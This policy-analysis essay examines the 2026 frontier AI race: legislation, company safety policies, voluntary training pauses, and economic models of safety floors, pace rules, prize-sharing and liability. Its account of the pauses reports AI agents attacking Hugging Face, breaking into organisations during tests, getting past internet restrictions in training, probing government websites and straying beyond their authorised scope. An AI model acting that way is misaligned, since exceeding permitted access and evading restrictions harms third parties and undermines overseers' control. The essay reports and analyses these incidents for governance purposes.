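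The US government came closer to imposing a common delay in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order with a 30-day window for the government to review powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order, Fortune (2026) reports. Some in the industry may have resisted the longer wait because even a common delay postpones everyone's revenue.

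Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as filling the gap. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The bill's original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

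Trahan's version also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), drawing on Politico's coverage, reports that it would require disclosure and audits of this work. Regulators would learn how far a company had automated its research, but the company could go on automating it.

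### What companies promise if rivals are less careful

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written their rivals' behaviour into their safety policies, in different ways.

In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

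As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the company can be cautious without losing the race only when it is ahead, so its promise is weakest when its competitors are close.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

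A safety floor would affect the two policies differently. If every developer had to have comparable safeguards before release, the situation that OpenAI's clause describes would not arise, as supporters of the equal-cost argument expect. Only a rule that also slowed rivals would satisfy Anthropic's condition, because under a safety floor alone, a company that paused would still lose ground to rivals that complied and kept developing.

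### Pauses that no rule required

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back several times in 2026. The table lists the main cases, based on company announcements and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Month | Developer | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models due for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
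| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | An agent got past internet restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
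| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got past the restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

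These cases count against the simplest version of the equal-cost argument, which holds that a developer can be careful only if its rivals are. OpenAI paused although nobody required its competitors to do the same, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic waited for a law. In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, the Los Angeles Times reported.

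But the pauses were short. OpenAI resumed its largest training run at the end of August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month that it announced its delay, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic then paused further frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

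Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Whether that is a large sacrifice depends on what the company gets in return. Gan's model gives a rough idea for a case where three firms are level in the race and one finishes six weeks late while the others don't slow down. With Gan's figures, the late firm loses a little under 4 percent of its expected payoff, because it is less likely to win the prize and gets paid later. But the delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, and the firm's own share of that benefit is worth almost exactly as much. The two nearly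 cancel because each firm in the model has already chosen its speed to balance the gain from going slightly faster against the loss of safety, so a small change in either direction barely affects its expected payoff.

Companies in a fierce race can therefore pause briefly at little loss, so short pauses are weak evidence that they would accept long ones. The 4 percent figure is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to any firm that has already balanced speed against danger.

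The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants everyone to do is a better clue. Since November, it has barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, and let a qualified agency extend it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Reuters drew attention to the gap.

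That is what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind, and also from one that wants its rivals to slow down. The proposed law would add 46 to 76 days per model to the wait Anthropic has already announced, while Google, which has announced no such wait, would have to add the full 60 to 90 days.

### What developers say is missing

Several developers have said they want more than common safety standards. The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), predates most of the pauses. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They think AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but don't yet ask anyone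 to slow down.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, commented that he signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge here means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Such knowledge would encourage restraint in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

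Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would buy much-needed time "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." There have been pauses since then, but no company has stopped altogether, which is consistent with his comment.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that he wanted limits on speed because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, since models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

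Amodei also argues that a coordinated slowdown would let companies take this time without losing their commercial advantage. This is the equal-cost argument applied to speed. He wrote that some ways of coordinating a slowdown are legally difficult and would need the government's support. He suggested that companies voluntarily set shared standards in the meantime, since laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

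Altman's reply was friendly, but he described the slowdown differently, tying it to the costs of monitoring and safety cases. He wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost". In his description, a company slows down because it does more safety work. If so, requiring the same safety work of every company would slow them all, and a separate speed limit might be unnecessary.

In Gan's model, safety work slows a company only if it takes compute from research, and Altman did not say where OpenAI would get the resources for safety work.

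Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. However, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the danger from customers who misuse a system, but it would not address Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

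Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A common limit on development speed adds little if companies can be trusted to delay their own models when something is wrong, but a company that delays one unsafe model to fix its flaws may still be developing the next one as fast as it can.

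The strongest objection from governments is that the rules would not bind rivals. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei partly accepts the American objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

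Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. This puts the United States as a whole in the position of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. An American speed limit would put American companies on equal terms with each other but would not slow their Chinese competitors. Amodei therefore wants agreements with China, as well as controls on the export of advanced chips, which would widen the American lead.

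Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Incidents, reputation and self-interest

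If companies slow down without a rule, something else must be restraining them. Four of the five cases in the table followed an incident or a bad test result, which suggests that companies worry more about trouble they cause themselves than about the general danger. This fits the models, because when a developer's agents break into another company, the developer bears much of the harm through lawsuits, angry customers and hostile politicians.

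Restraint of this kind begins only after a failure, so it could not prevent a disaster that gave no warning, and it lasts only until the company believes that it has fixed the problem. Companies also seem to respond less to one another's failures than to their own. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, which suggests that they do not already do so.

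Reputation can influence developers before anything goes wrong. In his second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as to be careful. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

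Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when it announced its delay, less than two weeks after they were first listed, according to Parekh. This is weak evidence that investors don't punish a company for slowing down, because it is one morning's price for a new stock that had just been falling. Investors may have admired the caution, or they may have expected a speed limit to protect Anthropic from its competitors.

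That last possibility is the basis of the most common criticism. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He particularly disliked Amodei's idea of exempting the labs from antitrust law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, warned that rules only large labs can afford to follow would let those labs shut others out.

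The charge has some force, since a speed limit that applies equally to everyone preserves the front-runners' lead, and an antitrust exemption would let competitors discuss matters they normally can't legally discuss. But other parts of Anthropic's position don't fit the charge. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite, as the technology industry's trade groups often have. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would also spare small developers the cost of complying, though not the effects of any agreements among the large ones.

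Sacks's test has a partial answer, because both companies held back without a law but only for weeks, and they kept releasing models. A company that sincerely wanted a common slowdown but couldn't risk a long one alone would have behaved this way, and so would one that wanted credit for slowing down while giving up little.

The companies' self-interest also doesn't settle whether they are right. Both firms in the two-firm example gained from a floor, so companies would be expected to lobby for one whether the equal-cost argument or its critics are right.

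### Why the record can't settle the question

A fair test of the equal-cost argument would need rules that hold all developers to a minimum level of safety, but the rules so far mostly impose the same paperwork. If developers keep racing, the argument's supporters can reply that no government has yet set such a minimum for all of them. If developers slow down, sceptics can attribute it to the attack on Hugging Face rather than to the rules.

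The rules are also recent. The EU could not enforce developers' duties until August 2026, the White House Accord dates from the end of September, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027. Developers plan their chips and training runs many months ahead, so most of what they did in 2026 reflects decisions they made before these rules could influence them.

The rules also don't cover everyone equally. Chinese developers have not signed the accord, and American companies face different requirements from state to state. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most. He has an interest in a single national standard, but if he is right, even a requirement that is the same on paper costs some competitors more than others.

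The timing of the companies' pauses does not show whether they paused because they feared an accident or because they expected regulation. Within five months, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which AI mattered to many voters. A company that expects regulation has reasons to slow down voluntarily, since doing so may give it some influence over what the new Congress writes.

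Judging by the models, the most important figure to watch is how a developer divides its compute between customers, safety and research on stronger systems, and whether the research share rises when safety requirements tighten. That figure is also private. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model or announces a pause, but a company could delay a release, publish a thorough safety report and move the spare chips into its next training run. If regulators collected these shares from every large developer before and after a real safety floor took effect, they could tell whether the companies had slowed down or only changed how they competed.

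## Changing the prize or the pace as well as the floor

A safety floor leaves developers free to compete on speed. A government that also wants to slow the race can limit speed directly or change what developers gain and lose by hurrying. Most such measures would work alongside a floor. A very demanding floor that requires a developer to prove its next step is safe before taking it could limit speed by itself.

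### A common pace rule

A common pace rule applies the equal-cost argument to speed, so that no developer falls behind by slowing down. The best joint rule for Gan's three firms stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If the chance at full speed is only 25 percent, the best rule is looser but still cuts it to about 4 percent.

A firm that slows down alone achieves much less. Gan fixes one firm's research share at a low level and calculates how its two rivals respond.

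| Restrained firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the restrained firm gives up nearly all its research, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. The rivals slow down a little. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful version of this result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in whose model a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. But in Gan's model with three firms, a small act of restraint slows the rivals only if the prize is more than three times what each firm gets either way. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

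A pledge by all three firms wouldn't hold without enforcement. At the joint pace, arriving a month earlier raises a firm's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, while the added danger lowers it by less than 0.1 percent. Each firm would therefore want to speed up in secret, which is the most serious practical objection to a pace rule.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two countries that agree to pause. The follower is six months behind and learns a lot from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause. After two years, a follower that secretly restarted would catch up in less than six months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. Deterring a secret restart therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs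 more than the pause is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, and a slow pace is easier to accept than a full pause. Still, a rule that lets companies accumulate chips while limiting how they use them gets harder to enforce every month. A limit lasting 69 months would need much cheaper monitoring than the example allows for, or a limit on the chips themselves.

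Even perfect monitoring at home does not constrain rivals outside the rule. Gan finds that some domestic rules make the leading country safer but the world less safe. Examples are a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag on the models that companies use for research, which resembles the wait that Amodei has proposed. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when a racing follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Compute floors do better in this respect because they spread the delay over the whole period.

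Competition law is the easiest obstacle to remove. Rivals who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel, which is partly why Amodei has asked for government support. Gan notes that under American guidance, officials judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by weighing their effects, and suggests separating agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. If Congress set the limit, companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves.

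The remaining objection is that people want the benefits of AI sooner. Gan's best rule counts only the firms' profits, so it ignores patients waiting for a new drug as well as bystanders harmed in a catastrophe. Suppose society loses 2.75 percent of everything at stake for each month of delay, instead of the 0.25 percent that the firms lose. By Gan's formulas, the best common limit on research is then 3.1 percent of compute. Under that limit, the takeoff period lasts about 37 months and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. So someone who values speed eleven times as highly as the firms do together should still want a common limit, but a much looser one.

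But if developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. In that version of the model, neither racing firms nor a joint rule would slow development.

### Sharing the prize

A pace rule limits how fast firms may pursue the prize for leading but doesn't change its size. A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, shrinks the prize by having developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes.

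Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which firms compete by cutting safety and enmity measures how much a firm minds losing. If the winner gives away a share t of the prize, the firms behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

Here d measures how much less a firm values donated money than money it keeps. If d is 0.3, a donated dollar is worth 70 cents to the firm. A pledge of half the prize then lowers an enmity of 0.5 to 0.29, which lets the leading firm be more careful without losing.

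The next table applies their formulas to two firms that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and a d of 0.3.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

Giving away half the prize removes only about 40 percent of the danger, so firms must pledge nearly all of the prize to make the race safe. They still gain from signing such a pledge, because a safe race is worth more to them than the money they lose. A full pledge benefits them as long as d is below about 0.42. With five firms the race is more dangerous, and a full pledge benefits each firm even if it values a donated dollar at only 33 cents.

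Safety floors make a narrow lead more valuable, and sharing the prize also weakens this effect. With a floor of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, a slight lead is worth 0.15, or 0.075 if the winner gives away half the prize. Sharing doesn't replace the floor, however, because evenly matched firms still stay at the minimum safety level unless they pledge to give away the whole prize.

In Gan's model, unlike Bova and colleagues', firms choose how fast to work. One of Gan's sensitivity checks amounts to sharing half the prize equally among the three firms. This cuts the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly below the 54 percent with a 25 percent safety floor and no sharing.

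The clause can fail before the race or after it. Firms won't sign if they place little value on the donations. In Bova and colleagues' version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout, perhaps in another country, would cancel it. Bova and colleagues find that most firms would still want a clause after learning who was ahead. They also find that a leader that is already fully safe gains nothing from one, and that any leader would like to weaken a strong clause.

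A winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall could have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it, so its promise would be least reliable just after it had built the most powerful technology in the world. They also assume that the prize can be divided. This is true of money, but a company that wants to lead because it trusts itself more than its rivals can't donate part of its leading position.

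### Publishing capability research

A firm can't get ahead on discoveries that its rivals already have. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every firm publishes its capability findings immediately, so all firms work from the same frontier.

A shared frontier removes both of the forces that make racing firms go faster than they would jointly choose. The contest for the prize disappears because a firm that does more research brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so its odds of winning stay at one in three. The hazard externality also disappears. When firms have separate frontiers, a firm that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it adds. With a shared frontier, its extra research moves the arrival date only a third as far as it would if all three firms did the same, so its benefit also shrinks to a third. The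 ratio of benefit to danger is then the same for each firm as for the industry, so each firm chooses the slow pace that the best common rule would set.

Gan lists three ways real publication falls short. First, firms that publish late keep a head start for as long as they wait. Under Gan's assumptions, a firm six months ahead of two level rivals wins 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Second, firms can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry. Third, foreign rivals can read published findings, and this problem could be large. In Gan's scenario of two countries, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, even without a policy of giving them away.

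Gan takes the danger to be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model therefore leaves out another risk of publication, that someone could use the research to build a weapon. The people who would gain most from open publication include those whom safety rules are meant to stop.

Publishing safety research avoids most of these objections but does less to discourage racing. It would make every firm's systems safer without changing the prize, so in Gan's model the firms would probably go faster and lose part of the safety gain.

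### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability and taxes target the danger that a developer ignores because others bear it. They are meant to outweigh the gain from being first, not reduce it.

In the two-firm example, a firm that hurried alone gained 6.8 and added two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost its rival 90. A tax equal to the increase in the rival's expected loss would be 1.8, so the firm would still gain 5 by hurrying. The tax would have to be at least 6.8 to remove the incentive, which means that a disaster must do at least 340 of harm to everyone else. At least 250 of that would have to fall on bystanders, more than the two firms together stand to gain. A serious AI disaster could easily do that much harm, but a tax that left out the harm to bystanders would not slow the firms at all.

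Developers also have to pay before a disaster, because in Gan's model a catastrophe already costs every firm everything it has, so a lawsuit afterwards can take nothing more. Tan therefore proposes that a developer deposit money before it deploys a system and lose the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In a two-player, winner-take-all race, Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice what the disaster would cost each player, which no company could afford.

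That figure seems too high for the rule Tan describes. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it regardless, and a certain loss deters more than a possible one. If an uncertified system had a 90 percent chance of being safe, a deposit of a fifth of the disaster's cost to each player would have the same effect. No company could pay that for a disaster that could end civilisation, but some could for a large, survivable one. Tan also thinks the mechanism works best for disasters of that kind.

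Partial liability would still help. If each of Gan's three firms counted 55 percent of the danger it added, instead of a third, the formulas give a research share of 11 percent and a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. If each counted all of it, the chance would be 33 percent. The prize accounts for most of the remaining risk. Tan likewise argues that when losing the race means losing everything, a developer may decide that winning is worth forfeiting its deposit. Tan would therefore combine the deposit with prize-sharing. The loser's required share rises with the size of the disaster but never exceeds half.

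A safety standard doesn't reward a firm for exceeding the minimum. Adding a charge on expected harm does, because each extra precaution or month of waiting that reduces the danger also reduces the charge. Qi's combination of a release standard with a tax relies on the same idea. The best objection is that the regulator has to estimate the danger, and informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more. If the regulator's estimate is far too low, the charge does almost nothing. A standard with a firm minimum protects against that mistake.

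### Fewer developers

In most of these models, a race with fewer firms is slower. Each extra firm is another rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the danger that each firm takes into account. Gan gives these results for firms that each have their own compute, with the safety share at 5 percent.

| Firms | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
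| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Going from three firms to two lowers the danger about as much as a 25 percent safety floor does. But the table assumes that an industry moving at a given pace is equally dangerous however many firms it has. If each firm's systems add their own danger, an extra firm doesn't always make the others race harder. The gain from the contest is then largest with three firms and falls with four or five. The total danger still rises with each firm that Gan adds, mainly because the number of dangerous systems grows.

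Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a fixed pool of resources. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. When there are few firms, giving each more resources makes a catastrophe less likely. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

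Critics of this idea have good reasons. Dziuda herself points out that competition often helps consumers and encourages innovation. A government that licensed two AI companies would give them control of the market, as opponents of the pacing proposals suspect. Their control over such an important technology might be dangerous even if the technology was not. A single company would have no one to race, and in Gan's model it would choose the slow joint pace. But it would weigh only its own gains and losses, and people outside it would have no vote on the decision.

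The number of developers may matter less than who they are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can improve outcomes under some conditions, because it gives people a safer route to the technology and private firms respond by being more careful. This depends on the government running its project cautiously, but governments also race.

### A floor that limits speed

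A floor could also limit speed without these added measures if it required developers to prove that their systems were safe before each further step in capability. Such a rule sets a level of safety instead of an amount of safety work, and developers have more to prove about stronger systems. A developer could then advance capability only as fast as it learned to make systems safe.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that controls how one developer divides its compute. The regulator promises to keep danger below a ceiling and to deliver new capabilities by certain dates. The ceiling determines the developer's speed.

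A calculation from Gan's formulas shows how much a ceiling on the hazard can slow developers. At full speed, the hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month and passes 10 percent a month by the fifteenth month. If a regulator forbids any developer to go above 1 percent, the limit starts to bind after about six months. From then on, a developer that keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety can advance only as its safety knowledge grows, and its takeoff period lasts about 66 months instead of 18. Moving more compute into capability research no longer helps. A developer that puts 25 percent into safety finishes in about 41 months, so developers still race, but they win by learning faster about safety.

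This is the strongest case for the equal-cost argument applied to speed, and it depends on what the rule covers.

The proof requirement has to cover training and internal use. If the proof is due only at release, developers can race to build stronger systems and use them in-house, as they could under Qi's release standard. The checks also have to be frequent, because nothing would limit speed between them. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the climb in capability takes about three months at full speed, so a review every six months could miss all of it.

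The requirement must also be one that money alone can't meet. If a company can satisfy it with a fixed number of tests, it becomes a fee or a delay, and equal fees and delays leave developers as eager to hurry as before. Independent assessors would have to judge the danger itself. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, imagines a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group thinks this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but it didn't use a model to get that estimate.

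A monthly ceiling isn't enough either, because small monthly risks add up. A developer that quickly reached the 1 percent limit and stayed there would face a total risk of about 47 percent over the 66 months. The best common pace rule takes only three months longer and carries a 6 percent risk, since it keeps capabilities low until developers have learned much more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains why waiting adds so little time. Compute keeps growing during the wait, so a developer that starts late needs only a small share of it to keep to the standard schedule and can use the rest for protection. A company paid only at the end would have good reason to wait, but one that sells each new system as it goes would rather raise capabilities early, so the rule also needs a limit on total risk.

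The hardest condition to meet is that someone must know how to prove that a powerful system is safe, and no one can do this reliably yet. Until someone can, a strict regulator would have to stop all progress, and a lenient one would accept weak proofs. If the regulator has set a deadline and safety research goes more slowly than it expected, it must either relax the ceiling or let the dates slip. Relaxing the ceiling would leave developers with an ordinary floor, so they could go on racing. Letting the dates slip would turn the floor into a pace rule.
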